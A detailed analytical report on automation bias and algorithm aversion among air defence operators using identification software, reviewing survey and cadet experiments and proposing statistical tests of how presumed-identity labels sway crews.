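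In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. In the ninth, they received no advice and had no chance to switch. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants switched their answer in 23% of the 80,158 rounds with advice. This figure understates how often they switched when the advice contradicted them. There were only two possible answers and the advice was apparently right half the time, so about half of it must have agreed with the first answer. If participants hardly ever abandoned an answer that the advice supported, they switched about 46% of the time when it opposed them.

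Participants averaged only 2.65 out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who are guessing have little to lose by following advice. The advice was no better than a coin toss, but participants could not have known that from its description. Switching therefore measures how willing people were to change their answer, which is not the same as automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how this willingness to switch varied with people's background in AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. After AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for people with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their interpretation,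 people with no background are averse to AI, people with some background rely on it too much, and people with a lot rely on it about the right amount.

The curve alone doesn't show that, because a person who switches less often isn't necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. The fall at the upper end also depends on relatively few people, since three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that went up to 0.86. Other results offer some more direct support. Among participants who did poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, though this measure doesn't count people who should have switched and didn't.

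### The West Point experiment

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

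Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. A regression that adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI gave 8.3% and 18.2%. The two pairs of figures differ mainly because they use different denominators.

The researchers say the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, making 1,180 trials, and 44% of those, or about 519, included AI advice. The reported total is 516, so it appears to include every easy trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice was right or agreed with the cadet. The public's total of 1,592 is consistent with this.

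| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of trials where wrong advice contradicted a right answer, if first answers were as accurate as in practice | 10% | 35% |

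The last row is the closest to what automation bias should mean here, because wrong advice can mislead only someone who would otherwise have been right. Cadets got 77% of practice rounds right and the public 52%, so there were more rounds in which wrong advice could mislead cadets. The row is a rough estimate, since the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden information, but it suggests that the published percentages understate the gap between cadets and the public.

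The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report it in 44.4% of cadet trials and 45.1% of public trials, and conclude that cadets were just as reluctant as the public to accept good advice. If the AI was right in about 258 cadet trials, the cadet figure of 229 trials implies that they rejected 89% of its correct advice. But at their practice accuracy, cadets would already have been right in about 199 of those 258 trials, and so would not have needed to switch when the AI agreed with them. The 229 trials therefore probably include many in which nobody rejected the AI's advice.

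If one removes those cases, cadets rejected about 30 of 59 correct contradictions, or half, and the public rejected about 304 of 382, or 80%. Cadets were less averse than the public by this estimate, as the researchers had originally predicted. But if the AI was right in 240 of the cadets' trials instead of 258, the cadets' figure would also be about 80%, so the published counts are too uncertain to show whether cadets were less averse. The counts also don't support the researchers' other conclusion, that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

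The paper's overall switching rates are also inconsistent. Its tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference. One guess is that the lower figures, which are about half the higher ones, count switches after only one kind of advice but divide by all the rounds. The tables are probably the better guide to how often people switched, because the 23% matches the rate in the original nine-country survey. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

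### Why the cadets did better

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but accept that their study can't prove it. The result has several other possible explanations. The public sample came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it three years later. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task, so they needed advice less.

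The difference remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, which is evidence against skill as the whole explanation. But AI background had no detectable effect. If learning about AI had protected the cadets, one might expect people with more AI background to make fewer errors. However, the regression assumed a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the larger survey.

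The cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as better tested. On the lower set of switching figures, they switched in 8.5% of rounds when told it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Whether it was described as an AI or a person made no significant difference. In the matched public sample, neither the adviser's testing status nor its identity made a significant difference. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but the advice was apparently no more accurate under one description than the other. The experiment therefore also shows that a reassuring label can increase reliance without any improvement in the software.

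Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. The cadets' results weaken that argument, but they don't show how air defence operators would perform, because the cadets were looking at a still picture and had no crew, no moving track and no missile to fire.

Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas operators often see the software's label first. People who have already answered may be more inclined to defend their choice. If so, the experiments would underestimate automation bias and overestimate aversion at a real console.

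### Combat identification aids and stated reliability

Long before the current interest in AI, researchers were testing identification aids for soldiers, including a type that puts an interrogator on a rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet, much like IFF for aircraft. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an experiment with an M16 rifle and an aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable, at different levels of visibility. The aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets participants shot at, and the size of the effect depended on visibility. There was no significant effect on how many threats they missed. The reported statistics imply only about 12 participants, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect smaller effects.

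If an aid is right only 60% of the time, its advice should raise an undecided soldier's confidence from 50% to just 60%. Soldiers can make that small adjustment only if they know how unreliable the aid is. Later experiments on rifle aids therefore tested whether telling some participants the aid's reliability changed how readily they identified a target as an enemy. If people use the information well, they should be more willing to treat a target as hostile when a reliable aid fails to recognise it as a friend than when an unreliable one does.

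People also respond to how an aid is presented. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people a target detection task with an imperfect aid. They described the aid as an expert or a novice, and varied its stated confidence. Participants were more willing to comply when the aid was described as an expert and its stated confidence was high. As with the cadets, that is reasonable if the description is accurate.

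Experience can change this initial trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites evidence that people tend to think automated systems very capable, from a 2002 study in which Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to predict how an automated aid would perform relative to a human assistant. It also cites Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) for the opposite tendency, in which people reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperforms human judgement. Air defence operators may see few such mistakes. If the software labels an airliner "suspect" and the aircraft flies away, the crew may never learn that the label was wrong. Their trust may then depend largely on the system's reputation, as it did for the Patriot crews in 2003.

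People made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite. Less accurate software can still mislead operators more often. If a program is right 99% of the time and operators follow 60% of its wrong advice, it misleads them in 0.6% of cases. A program that is right 80% of the time misleads them in 4% of cases even if they follow only 20% of its wrong advice. The more accurate program causes far fewer errors overall, but the crew is less likely to catch each one. The two survey experiments can't show the effect of consistent accuracy because half of their advice was apparently wrong and participants had only ten rounds.

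In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that detected, tracked and labelled objects. In fairly simple scenes, where people felt confident in what they could see, the labels made no significant difference to their choices. The researchers conclude that some of the alarm about such tools and some of the optimism are premature.

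This fits the idea that people use advice mainly when their own view is weak, but the experiments didn't test the uncertain cases in which an air defence crew needs help. The labels may also have added little, because software of this kind sorts objects into categories such as "person", "vehicle" or "building", which anyone with a clear view can do. A label such as "hostile" would be a judgement about something the operator can't see.

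None of this work directly examines operators who expect an enemy before the aid gives its advice. Greitzer (2009) argued that combat identification training has to counter the effects of expectation as well as teach skills. An operator might know exactly how reliable an aid is and still consider its reliability only when they dislike its advice.

### When the operator and the machine agree

Armed forces often treat a person's approval of a machine's recommendation as a second opinion. That approval is a weaker check when the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes.

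Suppose an operator and a program each misidentify 5% of aircraft. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same aircraft in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together, the rate is:

joint error = 0.05² + *r* × 0.05 × 0.95

At a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 2.6%, more than ten times the independent rate.

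| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | How often they disagree | Chance they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |

As the correlation rises, agreement between the operator and the program becomes less informative, though they may seem to be working better together because they disagree less often. At a correlation of 1, the operator's judgement adds no information to the program's.

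The problem is worse when hostile aircraft are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, and the operator and the program each correctly identify 95% of hostile aircraft and wrongly label 5% of the others hostile. Either one's "hostile" label has a 28% chance of being correct. If their errors are independent and both label an aircraft hostile, the chance rises to 88%. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 42%, because they would jointly mislabel about 26 harmless aircraft while correctly identifying about 19 hostile ones. A crew that assumed independence would think it had a strong case for firing when the aircraft was probably harmless.

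A shared presumption is an obvious reason the software and the operator might make the same errors. A briefing about an expected raid may lead an engineer to raise the software's prior probability that a contact is hostile, and also make the operator more suspicious. If an aircraft's transponder is faulty, neither receives its reply. If analysts with the operator's training labelled the software's examples, the software may have learned to make the same mistakes as the operator. The operator may also have seen the software's label before forming a view, in which case the operator's judgement partly repeats the software's.

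Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for air defence crews, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The two survey experiments can't be used to estimate it, because the researchers chose at random which advice would be wrong. The errors in the advice were therefore unusually independent of the participants' own, whereas real software would probably be wrong more often about aircraft that people also find hard to identify.

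### Whether the term blames the wrong people

Some researchers think the causes of automation bias often lie outside the operator's mind. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 report, trace it to three sources: the user, the design of the system, and the organisation's rules and training. They criticise the habit of attributing most car crashes to human error, since it implies that nobody else could have prevented them. They also cite the British Post Office, which wrongfully prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches because it trusted a faulty accounting system.

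Jovchevski and colleagues put more responsibility on operators, but only when operators have access to evidence that contradicts the machine. In their account, automation bias requires such evidence and can be weak or strong. In the weak form, which Jovchevski and colleagues consider a kind of negligence, operators follow the machine without consulting the evidence. In the strong form, operators know about the evidence and defer to the machine anyway, giving up a judgement they had a duty to make. The survey participants who changed a right answer to a wrong one were closer to the strong form, because they had already looked at the picture, though some may have been guessing.

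By this definition, a crew misled by a machine didn't show automation bias if it had no access to contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues nevertheless cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as examples. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide and couldn't see the wider air picture, so that case fits their definition poorly. It fits better if automation bias covers any excessive reliance on a machine, because the crew had been trained to trust the system. But under that broader definition, showing automation bias doesn't imply that the crew was at fault.

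Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that arise from an unreasonable workload. Their example is Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of potential targets in Gaza. They cite evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target, and argue that this was wrongful use of the system rather than a bias in the analysts. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that early reports of seconds-long reviews were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. The two groups disagree about what happened, but both place responsibility above the individual analyst.

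Workload also makes it harder to call the weak form negligence. Suppose an operator receives 200 recommendations in a shift, two of which are wrong, and each takes a minute to check. Checking them all would take three hours and twenty minutes. An operator who checks only the recommendations that look odd may be using the time well but will sometimes miss an error that looks ordinary. Whoever set the staffing level has more control over that risk than the operator does.

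These are good reasons not to infer blame from the term, but they don't justify abandoning it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which a checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. 75% of pilots complied when the checklist was automated, compared with 25% when it was traditional. A difference that large suggests automation can change how people treat contrary evidence. Researchers can measure this effect without deciding whether the pilots, the designers or the airline are to blame.

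Explaining an error as "algorithm aversion" can also misplace blame. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the Vincennes as an example, saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. But the ship's recordings show that Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

Policy has paid less attention to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin link the imbalance partly to research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. In air defence, however, an operator who rejects a correct "friend" classification may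 then fire on a friendly aircraft, which is as harmful as any action automation bias could cause.

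## How to measure the bias in a test

An air force can measure how much a "suspect" label sways its crews by showing them the same aircraft under different labels and comparing their answers. A label that is usually right should sway them somewhat, so testers have to work out how much of the effect is justified and count only the rest as bias.

### Swapping the label

In a label-swap test, testers replay the same recorded or simulated track labelled as "assumed friend", "unknown" and "suspect". The positions, speeds, IFF replies and radio calls stay the same, so any difference in the answers comes from the label or from chance. Testers should ask for the probability that the aircraft is hostile as well as a classification, because an operator's estimate can rise from 5% to 45% while their classification stays the same.

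Software can process the same track three times without the earlier runs affecting the later ones, but an operator may recognise a track they have already seen. Testers can avoid this by rotating the labels among three groups of operators, so that each group sees each track only once.

| | Tracks 1–20 | Tracks 21–40 | Tracks 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Assumed friend | Unknown | Suspect |
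| Group B | Unknown | Suspect | Assumed friend |
| Group C | Suspect | Assumed friend | Unknown |

The test rotates labels across operators, so each track appears under every label but no operator sees the same track twice. Hostile and harmless aircraft then get each label equally often, so the labels give no information about which aircraft are hostile. Operators who haven't been told this will look biased just for trusting labels that are normally useful.

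### Subtracting the justified shift

A fairer method is to draw each label at random, with probabilities that depend on what the aircraft really is, and to tell operators those probabilities. The figures in this section's examples are invented.

| | Assumed friend | Unknown | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Harmless aircraft | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.2 | 0.86 | 4 |

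Different operators still see the same track under different labels, but the labels are now as reliable as the testers say. Changing a label from "assumed friend" to "suspect" should multiply the odds that the aircraft is hostile by 20 (4 ÷ 0.2).

Suppose operators give a track a 10% chance of being hostile when it is an assumed friend and 80% when it is a suspect. The label justifies a rise to 69%, so most of the 70-point difference is sound reasoning. The unjustified part is easiest to measure in log odds:

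excess shift = ln(odds under "suspect" ÷ odds under "assumed friend") − ln(20)

The operators multiplied the odds by 36, so the excess is 3.58 − 3.00, or about 0.59. They treated the difference between the labels as 1.8 times as strong as it was.

The subtraction works only if the label adds information to the evidence in the replay. If an earlier crew chose "suspect" because the aircraft gave no IFF reply, and the operator can also see that the reply is missing, the label justifies no further shift. The whole factor of 36 in the same answers would then be excess. Testers therefore need to know how each label arose before they can measure the bias.

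An excess shift also doesn't prove confirmation bias, since the operators may have overrated the label before they saw any evidence. Testers can check by asking operators for a probability when the label appears and again at the end. If the excess is there from the start, better information about the labels should help. If it grows as evidence arrives, the operators are probably misweighting the evidence.

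### Reversing the order

For an order-reversal test, testers keep the label fixed and give two groups the same facts in opposite orders. The measure is:

order effect = ln(odds after hostile facts first) − ln(odds after friendly facts first)

Under Bayes' rule, the order effect is zero. If the groups finish at 70% and 50%, the effect is 0.85 in log odds. A positive effect means that early facts had too much influence, and a negative one means that late facts did. The display should show when each event happened, so that the groups differ only in the order in which they learn the facts.

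An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions, because officers can explain away some facts but not others, so testers should report each scenario separately. They should also give some tracks to two groups in the same order, to see how much the groups differ by chance.

Software that multiplies likelihoods should score exactly zero, but software that locks a label once the probability passes some threshold may not. A few replays would reveal this.

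### Contradicting the label late

In a late-contradiction test, evidence first builds up for one identity, and then contrary cues arrive one at a time. Testers count how many contrary cues arrive before the operator changes the label.

Suppose an officer is 90% sure that an aircraft is hostile, and a harmless aircraft is twice as likely as a hostile one to produce each new cue. Each cue then halves the odds that the aircraft is hostile, from 9 to 4.5, 2.25, 1.13 and 0.56, so an officer who drops the "hostile" label when the probability falls below 50% should drop it after four cues. An officer who drops it only after seven may be underweighting contrary evidence. But an officer who keeps the label until the probability falls below 20%, because a missed attack would be worse than a false alarm, should drop it after six.

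Running the test in both directions separates these explanations. In the reversed version, the officer starts 90% sure that the aircraft is harmless and receives cues that are twice as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one.

| Officer | Cues before dropping "hostile" | Cues before adopting "hostile" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, labels hostile above 50% | 4 | 4 | 8 |
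| Unbiased, labels hostile above 20% | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gives contrary cues half their proper weight, labels hostile above 50% | 7 | 7 | 14 |

A cautious threshold makes the two counts unequal but leaves their total about the same, while underweighting contrary evidence raises the total. The test doesn't show whether the third officer also underweights supporting evidence, which would make them slow to learn in general rather than biased towards the label.

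If only a person can change the identity assigned in a combat system, the software's label will stay the same however much contrary evidence arrives, and testers should report that as a separate result.

### Sensitivity and willingness to say "hostile"

Many tests will record only "hostile" or "not hostile". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can measure separately how well an operator tells hostile aircraft from others and how readily they say "hostile". This requires the false-hostile rate and the hit rate, which is the share of hostile aircraft that the operator calls hostile.

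sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-hostile rate)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-hostile rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2. A sensitivity of zero means the operator is guessing. A negative criterion means they are inclined to say "hostile", and a positive one means they are reluctant to say it.

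Suppose operators judge 200 hostile and 200 harmless tracks, with labels drawn as in the earlier table.

| | Assumed friend | Unknown | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks called hostile | 8 of 20 (40%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 117 of 120 (97.5%) |
| Harmless tracks called hostile | 2 of 100 (2%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Sensitivity | 1.80 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| Criterion | 1.15 | 0.00 | −1.11 |
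| Justified criterion | 0.89 | 0.09 | −0.81 |
| Justified false-hostile rate | 4% | 18% | 48% |

The label hardly affects how well the operators tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones, but it greatly changes how readily they say "hostile". Some of that change is correct. When half the tracks are hostile and both errors are equally bad, the criterion should be:

justified *c* = −ln(likelihood ratio of the label) ÷ *d′*

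This method assumes that the strength of the evidence follows normal curves of equal width for hostile and harmless aircraft. The operators' criterion moved by 2.26 between "assumed friend" and "suspect", but the labels justified a shift of only 1.71.

The last row of the table shows why raw false-hostile rates shouldn't be compared directly to measure bias. The rate for harmless suspects was 30 times the rate for harmless assumed friends, but an unbiased operator with the same eyesight and training would still have had a ratio of about 13. Even so, a commander may decide that no label should expose harmless aircraft to a 48% risk, however rational the operator is, and require a higher threshold or another check.

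The excess in this example is also only about one and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), so it could easily be due to chance.

Signal detection analysis can't distinguish whether operators classify too many contacts as threats because they misread the evidence or because they have a greater fear of missing an attack. Either can lower the criterion, which is the amount of evidence an operator requires before reporting a threat. Testers should state how serious each type of error is, and they need probability estimates from operators to find out how the operators weigh evidence.

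### Weighing evidence for and against

With a probability before and after each piece of evidence, testers can estimate its weight by regression, a method for fitting an equation to data:

ln(final odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(prior odds) + *s* × supporting evidence + *o* × opposing evidence

Each piece of evidence enters as the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. It goes in the supporting column if it points the same way as the operator's prior and in the opposing column if it points the other way, with zero in the unused column. An operator who follows Bayes' rule has *a* = 0 and the other three values equal to 1. An operator with confirmation bias has *s* greater than *o*. If *s* and *o* are equal but below 1, the operator gives all evidence too little weight. If *a* is positive, the operator leans towards "hostile" regardless of the label.

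Suppose an operator is 80% sure that an aircraft is hostile. A hostile cue with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises this to 96%, when the correct figure is 94%. A friendly cue of equal strength lowers it only to 67%, when it should be 50%. The supporting weight is therefore 1.3:

*s* = [ln(0.96 ÷ 0.04) − ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2)] ÷ ln(4) = 1.3

The same calculation gives an opposing weight of 0.5, which looks like clear confirmation bias.

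But an operator who gives all evidence a weight of 0.9 and counts the prior 1.4 times would produce exactly the same two answers. Testers can tell these two explanations apart only by varying the strength of the cues.

| Cue, after a prior of 80% | Bayes' rule | Operator who weighs evidence unequally | Operator who overcounts the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, likelihood ratio 4 | 94% | 96% | 96% |
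| Friendly, likelihood ratio 1/4 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Friendly, likelihood ratio 1/16 | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| Worthless, likelihood ratio 1 | 80% | 80% | 87% |

The worthless cue is especially useful. An operator who becomes more confident after seeing it has mistaken it for evidence, and disagreement about the strength of the other cues cannot explain the increase.

Unless testers guard against it, such disagreement is the main weakness of the regression. An officer who has seen many friendly transponders fail will rightly give a missing reply less weight than a tester whose figures come from the manufacturer. Testers can let operators learn the cues through practice with feedback, or ask them beforehand how often friendly and hostile aircraft show each one. If an operator's answers in the test conflict with their own estimates, the operator is making a mistake even if the tester's figures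 are wrong.

### Calibration under each label

Calibration means that of all the aircraft an operator calls 80% likely to be hostile, about 80% are. For each label, a simple measure is:

calibration gap = average stated probability − share of aircraft that were hostile

Testers should calculate the gap between the estimated probability of hostility and the actual hostile share separately for each presumed identity, since opposite errors can cancel out in an overall figure. Suppose an operator gives 100 assumed friends an average 10% probability of being hostile when 20 are, and 100 suspects an average of 90% when 80 are. The average estimate over all 200 is 50%, and half are hostile, so the overall gap is zero even though the operator relied too heavily on both labels, underestimating hostility among assumed friends and overestimating it among suspects by 10 percentage points each.

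An operator can have a gap of zero without looking at the evidence. In the 400-track example, 120 of the 150 suspects were hostile. An operator who said "80%" for every suspect without checking the radar would have no gap, but would also be unable to tell the hostile suspects from the rest. Evaluators therefore have to consider calibration and sensitivity together.

### The software, the operator and the pair

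Testers should run these tests on the software alone, on operators without its advice, and on both together. They can replay thousands of tracks through the software in every combination of label and order. Operators need rest, forget instructions and cost more, so their tests will be smaller.

The software and the operator can each show no bias when tested separately and still be biased as a pair. Suppose a track's radar evidence is neutral and the probability that it is hostile is 50% before anyone sees the label. Working separately, the software and the operator each correctly give 80% under "suspect" and 17% under "assumed friend", so neither has any excess shift. If the operator then sees the software's 80% and treats it as independent evidence, the label is counted twice, just as a shared prior is when a computer combines estimates from two radar stations without correcting for it.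 The operator reports 94% under "suspect" and, by the same mistake, 4% under "assumed friend". The odds that the track is hostile are then 400 times higher under "suspect" than under "assumed friend", when only a factor of 20 was justified.

The errors can also cancel, for instance if the software gives labels too much weight and a sceptical operator discounts its advice. The separate scores would not show whether the errors had cancelled.

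A useful test is to give operators comparable tracks under four conditions: no label or advice, only the label, only the advice, and both. If the advice affects operators more when it agrees with the label, testers can check whether the difference is larger than the evidence justifies. Unlike in the survey experiments, the advice should come from the real software, mistakes included, and operators should see it when they would in service.

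### What official guidance requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2012 version required designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*), and the 2023 version keeps that requirement. A label-swap test would be one way to check whether operators are exercising that judgment, but the directive doesn't require one.

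The directive may be about to change. Its latest revision dated from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. No updated version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The new version could be looser, since Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier order implied a reassessment of the department's existing restraints. It could also cover more systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, identification software would more clearly need scrutiny under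 the directive.

The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, gives more detailed rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. It requires testers to evaluate the AI together with its users, and to consider whether those users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It also requires independent test data that the developers never see. These rules are a sensible basis for testing the AI and its users together, but the manual contains no test of presumed identity.

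The Department of Defense manual gives accuracy, precision and recall as example metrics. Recall is the hit rate, and precision is the share of "hostile" classifications that are correct. Precision depends heavily on how many of the aircraft are hostile. For the "unknown" tracks in the 400-track example, it was 48 out of 62, or 77%. If only 2% of aircraft were hostile, the same hit and false-hostile rates would give a precision of 8%. A system could therefore meet a precision target on a test set with many hostile aircraft and still produce mostly false alarms in service. Reporting each metric separately for each presumed identity would take little extra work, because testers would already have the data.

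The manual also mentions combinatorial testing, in which testers systematically vary combinations of inputs. If they varied the presumed identity too, they would be running a label-swap test on the software using a method the manual already endorses. However, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cover a language model that advises a crew.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises teams that test systems during development. It says that testers can't check machine-learning models exhaustively, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output, and it lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test. It isn't aimed at systems whose only AI is a set of rules written by people, which it regards as ordinary software. Patriot's 2003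 missile criteria were rules of that kind. The department's companion guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) includes adversarial testing and certification by task. Certification by task would suit identification well, because a system might then need separate approval for spotting missiles and for recognising returning jets.

Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, builds on ethical principles that include mitigating bias and harm. NATO adopted a similar principle of bias mitigation in 2021. Its research groups have published methods for evaluating human-machine teams, but these don't bind NATO members. Neither the British nor the NATO principle mentions presumed identity. The United States, Britain and NATO don't appear to have published any official requirement to test the effect of presumed identity.

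MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes recent American procurement guidance that requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The guidance doesn't address confirmation bias, since a model could satisfy both conditions and still give too much weight to the word "suspect".

Military projects also don't always follow written guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October review of ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody would notice if a label became less reliable after the test and made the original estimate of a justified shift wrong.

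Faster approval makes the conditions of each test more important. In a memorandum signed in September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told approvers of counter-drone systems to reuse test results from other services and agencies, and to grant interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. In November he issued a corrected copy of recent counter-drone guidance, apparently this memorandum (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Reuse saves time, and a second unit with the same sensors and similar training might well have a similar sensitivity. But precision and calibration measured near a front line could be badly wrong at an airport, where nearly every drone is harmless.

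### Obstacles to a fair test

Testers often don't know what the aircraft in their recordings really were. If they keep only the tracks that someone later identified, they will probably be left with the easier ones, because ambiguous aircraft that flew away are the least likely to have a confirmed identity. Testers can calculate some measures of bias without knowing the true identity of each track.

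| Measure | Does it need each track's true identity? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw shift in a label-swap test | No | Identical replays |
| Excess shift | No | The label's reliability |
| Order effect | No | The same facts in two orders |
| Late-contradiction count | No | The strength of each cue |
| Evidence weights | No | The strength of each cue |
| Sensitivity, criterion and false-hostile rate | Yes | Enough tracks under each label |
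| Calibration | Yes | A realistic mix of traffic |

An air force could therefore start by using order reversal on old recordings to look for inconsistency. It would need simulated tracks or its own aircraft in an exercise to measure accuracy.

Hostile aircraft are rare in most airspace, so a test with realistic traffic would contain very few. If 2% of tracks are hostile, testers need 10,000 tracks to get 200 hostile ones. Adding more hostile tracks solves this but teaches operators to expect them, which changes their criterion and could change how they read evidence. One compromise is to measure hits and sensitivity in a session with many attackers, and to measure the false-hostile rate, which requires no hostile aircraft, in a separate long, quiet session. The quiet session is probably more important for protecting airliners.

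Secrecy limits who can check the results. Real IFF codes, radar signatures and engagement rules are classified. The late-contradiction count might be classified too, because an enemy who knew how many friendly cues make a crew drop the "hostile" label could try to supply them. Outside researchers could repeat a test of how people weigh evidence if it used a fictional mission, like the one in the Patriot trainer, but they would learn little about how often the real software is wrong. The best available check on the software is classified testing by a team independent of the developer.

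Operators who know that testers are watching may behave unusually well. If they guess that the labels are under test, they may distrust all of them, and the bias will seem smaller than it is in service. To avoid this, testers can hide a few label swaps in a routine exercise and explain them afterwards. Asking for a probability after every cue can also make operators think more carefully than they would in combat, so half the crews should answer only at the end. If their answers differ from those of the crews who gave running estimates, the questions have changed the bias.

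## How far the bias can be limited

An air force might want to promise that its crews and software will together label fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless aircraft as hostile. A test can support that promise only if it includes enough aircraft and resembles the conditions in which crews will work. If testing cannot support the promise, software and procedures can still reduce the harm from a wrong presumption, but they also slow the response to real attacks.

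### What a test can guarantee

Suppose testers run *n* independent tracks of harmless aircraft and the system calls none of them hostile. The true false-hostile rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly:

upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*

Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tracks without an error. If errors occur, the test has to be longer.

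| Errors in the test | 95% upper limit | Tracks needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ *n* | 105,000 |

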